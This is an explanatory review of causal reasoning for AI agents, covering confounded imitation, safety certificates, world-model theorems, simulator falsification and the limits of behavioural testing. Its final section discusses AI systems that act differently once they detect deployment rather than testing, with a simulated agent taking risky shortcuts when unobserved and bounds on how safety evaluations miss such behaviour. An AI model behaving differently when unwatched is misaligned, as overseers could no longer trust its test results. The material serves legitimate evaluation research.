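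Some disturbances are hidden from the expert too, such as a bump in the road that jolts both the driver's hands and the car. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) handles both kinds of hidden variable by using the earlier history of each recording as an instrument. The method outperformed earlier causal imitation methods on simulated control tasks. Like any instrument, the history has to be independent of the disturbance, and a road that is bumpy for miles would violate that condition.

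### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Sequence models, such as language models, predict the next item from the items before it. A simple way to turn one into an agent is to have it predict the next action and then take it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) shows that this can produce what the paper calls delusions, in which the agent treats its own actions as evidence about its situation.

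Suppose a harbour master who could see the pressure closed the harbour on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. A model learns from the harbour master's log, which omits the pressure. When the model generates today's entry, it closes the harbour with probability 0.34. If it does, it then predicts a storm with probability 0.66, because 79% of the closures in the log fell on low-pressure days. The correct probability is still 0.31, because the model's decision to close the harbour did not depend on today's weather.

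The error can grow with each action. If the harbour master also ordered extra mooring lines on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of others, the model will probably order them next. It will then predict as if the chance of low pressure were 97%. Two of its own outputs will have raised that figure from 30%, although it has observed nothing.

The correction is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. With p for pressure, a for the action and o for a later observation, the two calculations are

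P(p | a, o) ∝ P(p) P(a | p) P(o | p, a)

P(p | do(a), o) ∝ P(p) P(o | p, a)

The second leaves out the factor P(a | p), which describes how the harbour master used to choose. The agent can then learn only from what it observes. Seabirds stay ashore on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of other days, so if the agent sees that they have stayed ashore, the probability of low pressure rises from 30% to 63%.

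A model trained only to predict the log has no separate record of which factor to drop. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training in which the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden variable indicates the right action, and the model learns to predict that action instead of its own. For observations, the model learns from what actually happened. This requires an expert during training, so a fixed archive is not enough. Delusions do not arise without hidden confounders, and Ortega and colleagues expect many domains not to be significantly affected. In chess, for instance, both players see the whole board.

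### Estimating risk from someone else's decisions

Hidden variables can make a dangerous action look safe. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives an example with two hidden conditions, each present half of the time. A human operator can see which condition holds and chooses between two actions, picking them equally often in the first condition and never picking action B in the second.

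| | Safe in first condition | Safe in second condition | Safe in the records | Safe if the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 90% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Action B | 100% | 10% | 100% | 55% |

The records contain no accidents with action B, because the operator avoided B whenever it was dangerous. An agent that cannot see the condition that makes B dangerous would conclude that B is the safer choice, and it would have an accident nearly half the time.

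Jing and Nakahira propose a rule for choosing actions in such systems, which they call a safety certificate. It starts from a reference policy π. Let Q(x, u, t) be the probability of staying safe until the end if the agent takes action u in the visible state x at time t and follows π afterwards. The agent may take u only if

Q(x, u, t) ≥ Σ_u′ π(u′ | x) Q(x, u′, t)

so the action must be at least as safe as the reference policy is on average. Some action always qualifies, since the safest one cannot be worse than the average. If the reference policy would stay safe from the start with probability above 1 − ε, they prove that this level is never lost. At every step, the probability of staying safe from then on, averaged over what may have happened so far, remains at least 1 − ε, provided the agent can switch to π. The rule therefore needs a reasonably safe policy to begin with.

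Q concerns what happens when the agent acts, so the agent cannot calculate it just by counting outcomes in the records. It can use the front-door formula with a recorded step between the action and its result, possibly the force that a car's brakes apply to the wheels. The driver's command would have to affect the result only through that force, and the force itself must not depend on how slippery the road is.

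In a simulation, a car had to obey changing speed limits, and only the human drivers in the records could see how slippery the road was. The certificate met its 80% safety target, but an established method that used the recorded frequencies did not. However, Jing and Nakahira supplied unbiased values of Q, so the test does not show how well their method works when Q must be estimated from records. The theory also assumes that, given the visible state, the hidden variable does not depend on its own past, which is true of a slippery patch at a known place but not of brakes that stay worn for the whole journey.

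### Hazards that the sensors do not show

Robots can also miss hazards when no human expert is involved. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied world models that compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how these change with the robot's actions. If the images do not reveal a danger, such as high temperature, those numbers may not represent it, and the omission is harder to notice than when a designer lists the variables by hand.

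The first experiment was about what Kim and colleagues call an estimation gap, where the robot's observations do not show whether it is in danger now. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it from exceeding 72°C. The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and thermal images, using 180 recorded movements. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan when the model predicted overheating. Over 20 trials, the filter with thermal images always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

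Accuracy partly hid this weakness in the colour images. A simple classifier could tell safe from overheated wax with 87% accuracy from the colour images and 97% from the thermal ones. But most images showed safe wax, so a classifier could score well by labelling nearly every image safe. The colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheated, compared with 80% for the thermal images.

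Kim and colleagues then trained a model to predict thermal images from colour images, so that the robot needed only the colour camera during operation. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images still carried little information about temperature, so the robot lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than it did with the filter that used thermal images. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how close the danger is.

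In the second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. It could recognise a spill once it happened but could not predict it, which the paper calls a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

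To address this, Kim and colleagues made the robot more cautious by having it stop whenever the predicted probability of a spill exceeded a limit. They used the 50 spills to set that limit, aiming to let through about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill.

| | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Highest spill probability allowed | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Poured with a filled bottle | 14% | 14% |
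| Poured with an empty bottle | 18% | 60% |

Both robots were now about equally safe, but the colour-only robot also refused most harmless movements. The target rate holds only if later trials resemble the 50 used to set the limit. For example, a finer grain that flows at a smaller tilt could make the robot spill more often than intended.

### When a test is worth its cost

An agent that lacks a sensor can sometimes find out what it needs to know by acting. The planning framework of Ceriscioli and Mohan, which gives each possible shift σ a probability, also covers a hidden state s. The agent keeps a joint probability b(s, σ), and after it takes action a and observes o, the new probabilities are

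b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ_s b(s, σ) P(s′ | s, a; σ)

The probabilities have to be joint because one observation can bear on both questions. Suppose the keeper thinks there is a 20% chance that the needle has jammed at low, and this morning it reads low. That raises the probability of a jam to 42% and of low pressure to 58%. If the keeper then learned that the needle had jammed, the probability of low pressure would fall back to 30%, but it would rise to 79% if the needle turned out to be working.

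Suppose a day in port costs the fishing fleet £1,000 in lost catch, and a storm at sea does £2,000 of damage. The chance of a storm is 51%, so sailing costs £1,019 on average and the boats should stay in port. But the keeper can first take a minute to open the case and nudge the needle to see if it springs back. If it has jammed, the boats should sail, at an average cost of £620. If it is working, they should stay, at a cost of £1,000. The test lowers the average cost from £1,000 to £839, so it is worth up to £161.

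Now suppose the case is sealed, and only a workshop across the bay can check the needle in time. One of the four boats would have to take it there, and a storm would do £500 of damage to that boat. The expected damage is £255, which is more than the information is worth, so the keeper should leave the boats in port without having the needle checked.

The theorem by Ceriscioli and Mohan on the structure of such problems helps explain why information has value. The expected payoff of any fixed plan is a linear function of the agent's probabilities. The agent picks the best plan, so the best achievable payoff is the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex. A test replaces a vague belief with one of several more definite ones, depending on the result. Because of the convexity, this can never lower the average payoff, before counting the cost of the test. It raises the average only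 if some result would change the agent's decision. If a storm did £10,000 of damage, the boats should stay in port whether or not the needle had jammed, so even a cheap test would be pointless.

Waiting for more data is sometimes an option. One normal reading would rule out the jam, and three more low readings on independent days would raise its probability to 95%. But the keeper still has to decide about the boats each day while waiting.

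Deciding whether a test is worthwhile requires estimating its danger, which may depend on what the test is meant to find out. A robot that checks the bottle by tilting it until something falls out will spill the rice if the bottle is full. A driver who brakes hard to check for ice will skid if the road is icy. Braking gently at low speed on an empty road gives much the same information at far less risk.

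### Refuting a simulator

An agent might test an action in a simulator instead of in the real world. The developer then needs to know whether the simulator correctly predicts the effects of actions. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) examines what a developer can learn about this from recorded data. A digital twin is a simulation that predicts how a real process will respond to different actions. The paper calls a twin correct if, for every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would.

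Without further assumptions, recorded data can be used to show that a twin is wrong but not to confirm that it is right, even if the data are unlimited. For example, the bounds calculated earlier put P(storm | do(needle low)) between 0.22 and 0.88. A twin that gives 0.9 must be wrong, but one that gives 0.66 passes this check even if the needle has no effect on storms.

Cornish and colleagues extend these bounds to sequences of actions, such as a particular series of hourly treatments. For a group of patients defined by their condition during treatment, they use the recorded outcomes of those who received exactly that series. For patients who fitted the group until their treatment departed from the series, they substitute the lowest possible outcome to get the lower bound and the highest to get the upper bound. If 70% of the patients received the full series, the interval covers 30% of the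 possible range.

The study applied its method to Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, using data from the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis. It used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses that would all be true if Pulse were correct, and tested them on the rest. The procedure limited the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. It rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood and 21 of 94 about sodium. With simpler bounds that ignore how patients change after the first observation, it rejected one of 46 hypotheses about chloride and nine of 46 about sodium. Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature, and overestimated sodium and glucose.

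Comparing a simulator's output directly with the records can be misleading. For blood bicarbonate, the test refuted one set of predictions that was fairly close to the recorded averages. It could not refute another set that was further away, because hidden differences between patients might explain the gap. The method also assumes that patients respond to treatment the same way when doctors use the simulator as they did when the hospital collected the data.

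### Learning how to experiment

An agent can also learn from records how to experiment. Suppose the records show people using unfamiliar machines. They try each lever in turn, note which one opens the door and then use it. An agent that only imitates these people could learn the procedure and apply it to a new machine. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) provides evidence that this can work, particularly when the training data include explanations. This is consistent with the limits on observational data, because the agent only has to learn the strategy from the records and can find out which lever works through its own interventions on the new machine.

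They made simplifying assumptions in their settings and leave open whether agents could learn such strategies in practice without those assumptions. They still expect that language models will develop more robust strategies if they also train by acting than if they learn only from passive data.

*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes a way for language-model agents to experiment without being told what to measure. The agent acts, looks for any change in its surroundings, and strengthens, weakens or switches off one factor at a time to see whether the change follows. Su reports that this made identifying the relevant factors more efficient and reliable.

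The procedure resembles the experiments described earlier but lacks some of their safeguards. The agent keeps changes that regularly accompany its actions, but nothing randomises when it acts, so an agent that always opens a window when the sky clears might conclude that opening the window causes the sky to clear. The agent also uses a language model to predict results and focuses on changes that match. This saves time on familiar problems, but it could lead the agent to overlook a side effect the model did not predict.

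## What success under shift implies about an agent's causal knowledge

An agent with a correct causal model can work out good decisions for new conditions. Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that decides well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. A precursor is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970. They proved only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and a function that ignores the state would qualify. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim it is often cited for, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

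### The decision task and the theorems

A decision task has a decision D, a utility U, and a set of chance variables that describe the environment. The agent chooses D after seeing some or none of the chance variables. For example, a forecaster might guess each day whether a storm will come, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The theorems require that the chance variables include all common causes, although the agent need not see them. They also require that the decision not affect the environment, which is true of weather forecasts. Finally, no single policy can be best under every distribution, because an agent could then succeed by following that policy without knowing anything about the environment.

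The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Jamming the needle at low is a local intervention with a constant f. Mounting the dial backwards, so that low and normal are swapped, is also a local intervention, but the needle still responds to pressure. Soft interventions in general can also make one variable depend on another, and whether this creates a cycle depends on the graph the analyst is trying to find. A mixture of local interventions carries out one of several at random, with stated probabilities.

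A policy oracle is a function that takes a description of a shift and returns the agent's policy under that shift. It is optimal if the policy always has the highest possible expected utility, and δ-optimal if its regret never exceeds δ. Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about such oracles:

1. For almost all decision tasks, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility.
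2. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow linearly with δ.
3. A causal model determines optimal policies under every soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows linearly with the error.

The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases. Suppose the utility is D + Y, and X affects the variance of Y but not its mean. Then X is upstream of the utility, but no change in X affects the expected utility of any decision, so an optimal agent can ignore X.

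### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Suppose the forecaster sees nothing of the weather but knows which interventions may happen and how likely they are. With probability q, somebody forces the pressure to low, and otherwise somebody prevents a storm. If X = 1 stands for low pressure and Y = 1 for a storm, this is a mixture of do(X = 1), with weight q, and do(Y = 0), with weight 1 − q. Let

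p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

The probability of a storm is then qp. The forecaster should guess "storm" once this exceeds one half, so if p is above one half, the best guess flips at

q = 1/(2p).

An analyst who doesn't know p can find it by varying q until the guess flips. If the flip comes at q = 0.625, p is 0.8. The general formula in the appendix to Richens and Everitt's paper gives the same result, although the sentence after it swaps the two sides of the flip. The second intervention is necessary because the analyst could learn only that p exceeds one half from the guess under do(X = 1) alone.

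Other mixtures reveal the rest of the model.

| With probability q | Otherwise | Best guess flips at | Probability of a storm in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| somebody sets pressure to low | somebody prevents a storm | q = 0.625 | 0.80 |
| somebody sets pressure to normal | somebody causes a storm | q = 0.556 | 0.10 |
| nobody interferes | somebody causes a storm | q = 0.725 | 0.31 |

The first two rows differ, so pressure affects storms. By combining them with the third row, the analyst recovers the pressure mechanism from guesses about storms alone: pressure is low with probability (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.3.

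These guesses contain no information about the needle, which is not upstream of the utility. That changes if the forecaster can see the needle. Suppose that, with probability q, somebody sets pressure to low and causes a storm, while the needle works normally. Otherwise, somebody sets the needle to low and prevents a storm. A forecaster who sees a low reading should guess "storm" when 0.9q exceeds 1 − q, which happens when q is above about 0.526. The value of q at which the forecaster switches therefore reveals that the needle reads low with probability 0.9 when pressure is low.

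The general proof works upstream from the utility in the same way, one variable at a time, while interventions hold the variables off the path fixed. With n two-valued variables, describing how each one responds to every setting of the others can take n·2ⁿ⁻¹ probabilities, or about ten million for 20 variables. The proof shows that the agent's policies contain this information, but it gives no practical way to extract a large model.

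An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If the forecaster's accuracy can be up to five percentage points below the best possible, the first flip can lie anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, so the analyst's estimate of p lies between 0.76 and 0.84. If the limit is one point, the estimate lies between 0.79 and 0.81. The procedure cannot detect effects smaller than these errors, so the recovered graph may lack weak arrows. However, the procedure adds an arrow only when the errors cannot explain the difference.

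Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 random environments. Each had two hidden variables, joined by an arrow in a random direction, and a decision with two options. They compare this to a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients who may have two diseases that nobody can observe. By curing one disease and watching how the doctor's prescriptions adapt, an analyst could learn whether the cured disease causes the other. With a regret bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the procedure found the right graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

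For the simulation, the researchers calculated the best decision in each case instead of training an agent, and they chose at random between the two options whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. A trained agent might err consistently in one direction, and the simulation does not show how well the procedure would work in that case. The analyst also has to know the list of variables and the utility function.

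### Why transfer can require causal discovery

The theorems limit what machine learning methods can achieve when they train in one environment and must work in another. If a method produces good policies for all the shifts in question, those policies contain a causal model, which the method must have obtained from its training data and built-in assumptions. If the data and assumptions do not identify the causal structure, no method can guarantee good policies for all these shifts.

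Suppose a forecaster has only a log of pressure and storms and cannot tell from it which causes the other. Someone then forces the pressure to low, and the forecaster knows this. The probability of a storm is 0.8 if pressure causes storms and 0.31 if storms cause low pressure, so the best forecast is a storm in the first case and no storm in the second. Always predicting a storm has a regret of 0.38 in the second case, and never predicting one has a regret of 0.6 in the first. Even a forecaster who chooses between the two predictions at random cannot keep the regret below 0.23 in both cases.

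In machine learning terms, pressure is a feature and the storm is the label. Intervening on pressure causes a covariate shift, and intervening on the storm causes a label shift. A method that can adapt to either shift has solved a causal discovery problem, so every limit on causal discovery also applies to such methods. Assumptions that get around these limits, such as additive noise, help these methods too. Unlabeled data from the new environment can also help. For example, if somebody prevented storms and low pressure became rarer, storms would have to affect pressure.

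Pearl and Bareinboim's transport results apply when the analyst's assumptions are expressed as a causal graph, but a neural network might rely on some other regularity. Richens and Everitt's theorems cover that case too, because they depend only on the agent's policies, not on how it arrived at them.

These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observational data almost never determine the effects of all interventions. Each answer from a policy oracle gives the best decision under some intervention, so it is interventional information. Surprisingly, the analyst can calculate how all the upstream variables affect one another just from how a single variable, the decision, responds to interventions. An agent with only observational data and no further assumptions could not have learned the oracle's policies.

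### How much success is enough

The theorems apply only to agents that do well under shifts to every upstream variable, and success under fewer shifts may require very little knowledge. Suppose a forecaster sees the pressure and predicts a storm whenever it is low. This rule remains optimal however often pressure is low, even if somebody controls the pressure. Perfect performance under all such shifts therefore shows only that storms are more likely than not at low pressure and less likely than not at normal pressure. To recover the actual probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1, the analyst would also have to interfere with the storms. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model. By that standard, good results on a benchmark with a handful of environments are weak evidence of causal knowledge.

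The theorems also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their conclusion more general, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that can adapt without being told the shift could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information, so it needs at least the same causal knowledge. The argument is correct, but it applies only to agents that succeed in adapting. The forecaster who cannot observe the weather could never detect a shift unaided. Real agents have to infer shifts from their observations, as in the planning framework of Ceriscioli and Mohan, and many will be unable to do so reliably enough to meet the regret bound.

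The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its policy is what Richens and Everitt call "informationally equivalent" to one, meaning that one can calculate either from the other. The agent need not contain a component that represents pressure or calculates its effects, since an enormous table listing the best decision for each shift would satisfy the theorem. The analyst also chooses the variables, so the recovered graph need not correspond to the agent's own concepts, if it has any. The theorem also does not predict how the agent will act in conditions where nobody has observed it.

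Evidence about an agent's internal representations has to come from examining its internals. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study in which Li and colleagues examined a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered it, the network's predictions changed as if the board itself had changed, even for board positions unlike those in the training data.

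### Agents that change their environment

A forecast doesn't affect the weather, but most agents affect the conditions that determine their success. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such agents. A decision task is "mediated" if the decision influences the utility through the environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls a garden sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using the sprinkler.

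The extension needs more background knowledge. The workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) assumes that the analyst already knows the direct causes and direct effects of the decision, the other direct causes of those effects, and all the arrows among these variables. It also assumes that the analyst knows the mechanisms of the chance variables that the decision directly affects. In the sprinkler example, the analyst must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, so there is little left to discover except how often it rains in each month. The result is therefore less useful for learning what an agent knows about the immediate effects of its own actions, which may be what an analyst most wants to know.

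The recovery step is the same as before. In the worked example, the agent's decision affects B, and the agent scores if its decision matches A. The analyst mixes do(B = 0) with do(A = 1) and finds a flip at 5/7, which means A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is set to 0. When B is set to 1, that probability is 0.1, so B is a direct cause of A.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), adds an example in which two agents share a utility and only one is known to be robust. The analyst fixes the other agent's policy, treats its decisions as another chance variable, and recovers the causal model from the robust agent's choices. In this model, the variable the second agent observes is irrelevant to the task. The analyst can then use the model to find the second agent's best policy. The algorithm assumes that the robust agent is optimal, and the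 paper leaves agents with some regret to future work.

### Agents that can reach many goals

An agent can also be general in the sense of achieving many goals in a single environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must encode a predictive model of its environment. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

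Here a world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

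The proof again looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot can open a stiff door with probability 0.8 on each attempt. The analyst offers it a choice between two goals for 100 attempts: to open the door at most r times, or more than r times. When r is small, the second goal is easier. The first becomes easier when r reaches about 80, so an optimal robot's switch reveals the probability of opening the door. In general, the error in each recovered probability P is at most

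√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.06. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the bound rises to 0.18, but falls to 0.018 if the agent can maintain that rate on goals with 10,001 steps. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have accurate knowledge if it maintains its success rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

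The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy compatible with any transition probabilities.

The recovery method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a model, at least in small environments where the agent sees everything.

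Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. They also say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn when some variables are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise their actions, though the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. The paper also proves that less general agents already encode enough information to recover a model.

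A world model of this kind contains less causal information than the one in the theorems about shifts. Suppose an agent's state includes both the air pressure and the needle, and both change between steps. To achieve its goals, the agent needs to know how likely each combination of pressure and needle reading is after each action, but not whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure within a step. This direction matters only if somebody jams the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, so an agent that can achieve any goal in one environment may still fail when a mechanism changes.

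## What tests show about an AI system's behaviour after deployment

Developers test an AI system before release and use the results to predict its behaviour afterwards. This is an inference across a distribution shift, because users, requests and tools can all differ between the tests and real use. The system may also respond to the difference itself. Let x be a request, a the system's action and c a context variable, often hidden, with the values test and deployment. The developers want to know

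P(a | x, c = deployment)

but their tests only provide data on P(a | x, c = test).

For a given request, an AI system behaves the same way in testing and deployment if the context affects its action only through the request. In a causal graph, this strong assumption means that no arrow runs directly from context to action. If that arrow may exist, test data alone cannot identify behaviour in deployment, because they include no cases from the deployment context.

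### Different systems with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem. Alignment here is a hidden property that governs how a system behaves in every possible interaction, and the tester tries to infer it from behaviour. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes only a finite set of interaction histories.
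2. The system's behaviour may depend on a signal that is correlated with the test, such as the format of the prompts.
3. At least two hypotheses about the system imply the same behaviour on every history in the test but different behaviour on others.

Under these assumptions, the test cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. The proof writes out the probability of a history of inputs o₁, o₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, … when the system receives the signal z:

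P(history) = Σ_z P(z | test) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | earlier steps) π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z)

The test procedure determines the first two factors. The third is the system's policy, which by assumption is the same under both hypotheses for every history and signal that can occur in the test. Each possible result therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, however often the tester repeats the test.

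The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The second isn't necessary, since a system that ignores every sign of being tested could still behave differently on requests nobody tried. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and does not claim that testing is uninformative. A failed test is strong evidence because it counts against every hypothesis under which the failure would not occur, but a whole class of hypotheses remains possible after a pass. Trusting the system may still be reasonable if training rarely produces systems that fit the bad hypotheses in that class, but the test can't provide evidence for that.

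A simulation in the same preprint shows how large the difference can be. Agents had to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always marked the bridge in the tests, but were there only half the time in deployment. One agent avoided lava with or without guardrails, while another took a risky shortcut whenever it saw few of them. Each agent completed 100,000 runs under both conditions.

| | Failures in the tests | Failures in deployment |
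|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when guardrails are few | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Santos-Grueiro wrote the second agent's rule by hand, so the simulation illustrates the theorem and says nothing about how often training produces such agents.

How far behaviour can differ depends on how well the system can tell the contexts apart. Let V be the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any action or set of actions, and let I be the information (in nats) that the system's observations carry about the context. If both contexts are equally likely beforehand, then

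V ≤ √(2I).

With I = 0.005, for example, no probability can differ by more than 0.1. More realistic tests therefore reduce how much a system's behaviour can change after release, whatever its goals. But I covers everything the system observes, including requests, so it will be large whenever people ask for different things in deployment than in the tests.

### Predicting an agent's decisions after a shift

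An observer who assumes more about a system can sometimes predict part of what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. They assume this model is "grounded", meaning it gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent. As in the previous section, the model only has to describe the agent's behaviour.

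In one example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. After deployment, all patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level 40% of the original patients already had. The drug changes nothing for that 40%, but the observer doesn't know what would happen to the other 60%.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, original patients | 40% | 60% |
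| Recovered and had the fixed blood pressure anyway | 20% | 40% |
| Lowest possible recovery rate with the second drug | 20% | 40% |
| Highest possible recovery rate with the second drug | 80% | 100% |

The reasoning is the same as for the bounds on the effect of setting the needle. Because the two ranges overlap, the agent could have learned a model in which either treatment is better. Bellot and colleagues construct one model of each kind, and both fit the original data perfectly. With the second drug, the recovery rates are 20% for A and 80% for B in one model, and 80% for A and 40% for B in the other.

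If the ranges do not overlap, the observer can rule out a decision. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can exclude decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, recovery) > P_d*(z, recovery) + 1 − P_d*(z)

where z is the value that the intervention sets and the subscript shows which decision the agent takes. Suppose 80% of the original patients had the fixed blood pressure, and that all of them recovered with B and half with A. Recovery with the second drug would then lie between 80% and 100% for B and between 40% and 60% for A, so the agent would not choose A. Prediction works better when the new condition was already common in the old environment. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges.

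Prediction becomes harder as the assumptions weaken. In the original example, the advantage of B over A in the agent's model lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If the model's probabilities can be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1), the range widens to −0.55 to 0.88. If the agent pursues a stand-in for recovery that is satisfied in at least 90% of recoveries, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If nobody knows how the agent's goal relates to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, which includes every possible value.

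Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer also cannot rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data look like, if the agent learns that a mechanism has changed but not how. The observer also cannot tell from behaviour whether an agent's model treats its decisions as fair, if fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. The possible differences between those two outcomes always span an interval of width 1 that includes zero.

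Developers rarely know a language model's utility function, or whether it has a stable one. These bounds are therefore best read as a limit on what can be learned from behaviour in favourable conditions.

### How far wrong an estimate of risk can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how accurately a tester can estimate the risk of deployment when a hidden context affects the system's behaviour. Let ε be the share of test inputs on which the context is active, δ the share of deployment inputs, and L the difference in average loss between inputs with and without it, where losses run from 0 to 1. A passive tester draws m test inputs at random and sees only the system's outputs. The system is either safe or differs from a safe one only when the context is active. For any method of estimation, the expected error in the worse of these two cases is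 at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that the context never appears during testing. Suppose the context occurs once in 1,000 test inputs and in half of all deployment inputs, the loss gap is 1, and the tester draws 100 samples. The bound is then 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. A simplified version, which applies when mε is at most 1/6, gives 0.10.

The bound is conservative in this example, where the true risk is either 0 or 0.5. An unsafe system would produce nothing unusual in about 90% of test runs. After such a run, a tester does best to report a risk of about 0.24, which makes the expected error about 0.24 whether or not the system is safe.

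On average, the context first appears after 1,000 samples. Testers need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 4,600 for a 99% chance. Changing the inputs is much more efficient than adding more of the same. If testers made the context appear in 10% of their inputs, they would need only about 30 samples for a 95% chance. With inputs from real use, where the context appears half of the time, five samples would give a 97% chance. However, testers may not know which context to look for, and inputs from real use may not exist before release.

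An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Srivastava's bound for this case is

(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

or about 0.0002 in the example. It rests on a worst case in which earlier outputs give no clue about where the affected inputs are, so clever choices don't help. But in that worst case, the context is as rare in deployment as in the tests, so the risk itself is only about 0.001. To prove that an adaptive tester can miss a large risk, Srivastava adds standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography and supposes that the deployment environment contains secret information the tester lacks. A tester with limited computing power may then fail to distinguish a safe system from one that is unsafe on every deployment input.

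A white-box tester can also look inside the system, using a probe that indicates whether the context is active. The probe's quality γ is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has γ = 0.8. According to Srivastava, a tester can estimate the risk to within e, with a failure probability of at most η, from

18 ln(12/η) / (γ²e²)

samples each from the tests and from deployment. For γ = 0.8, e = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is about 62,000.

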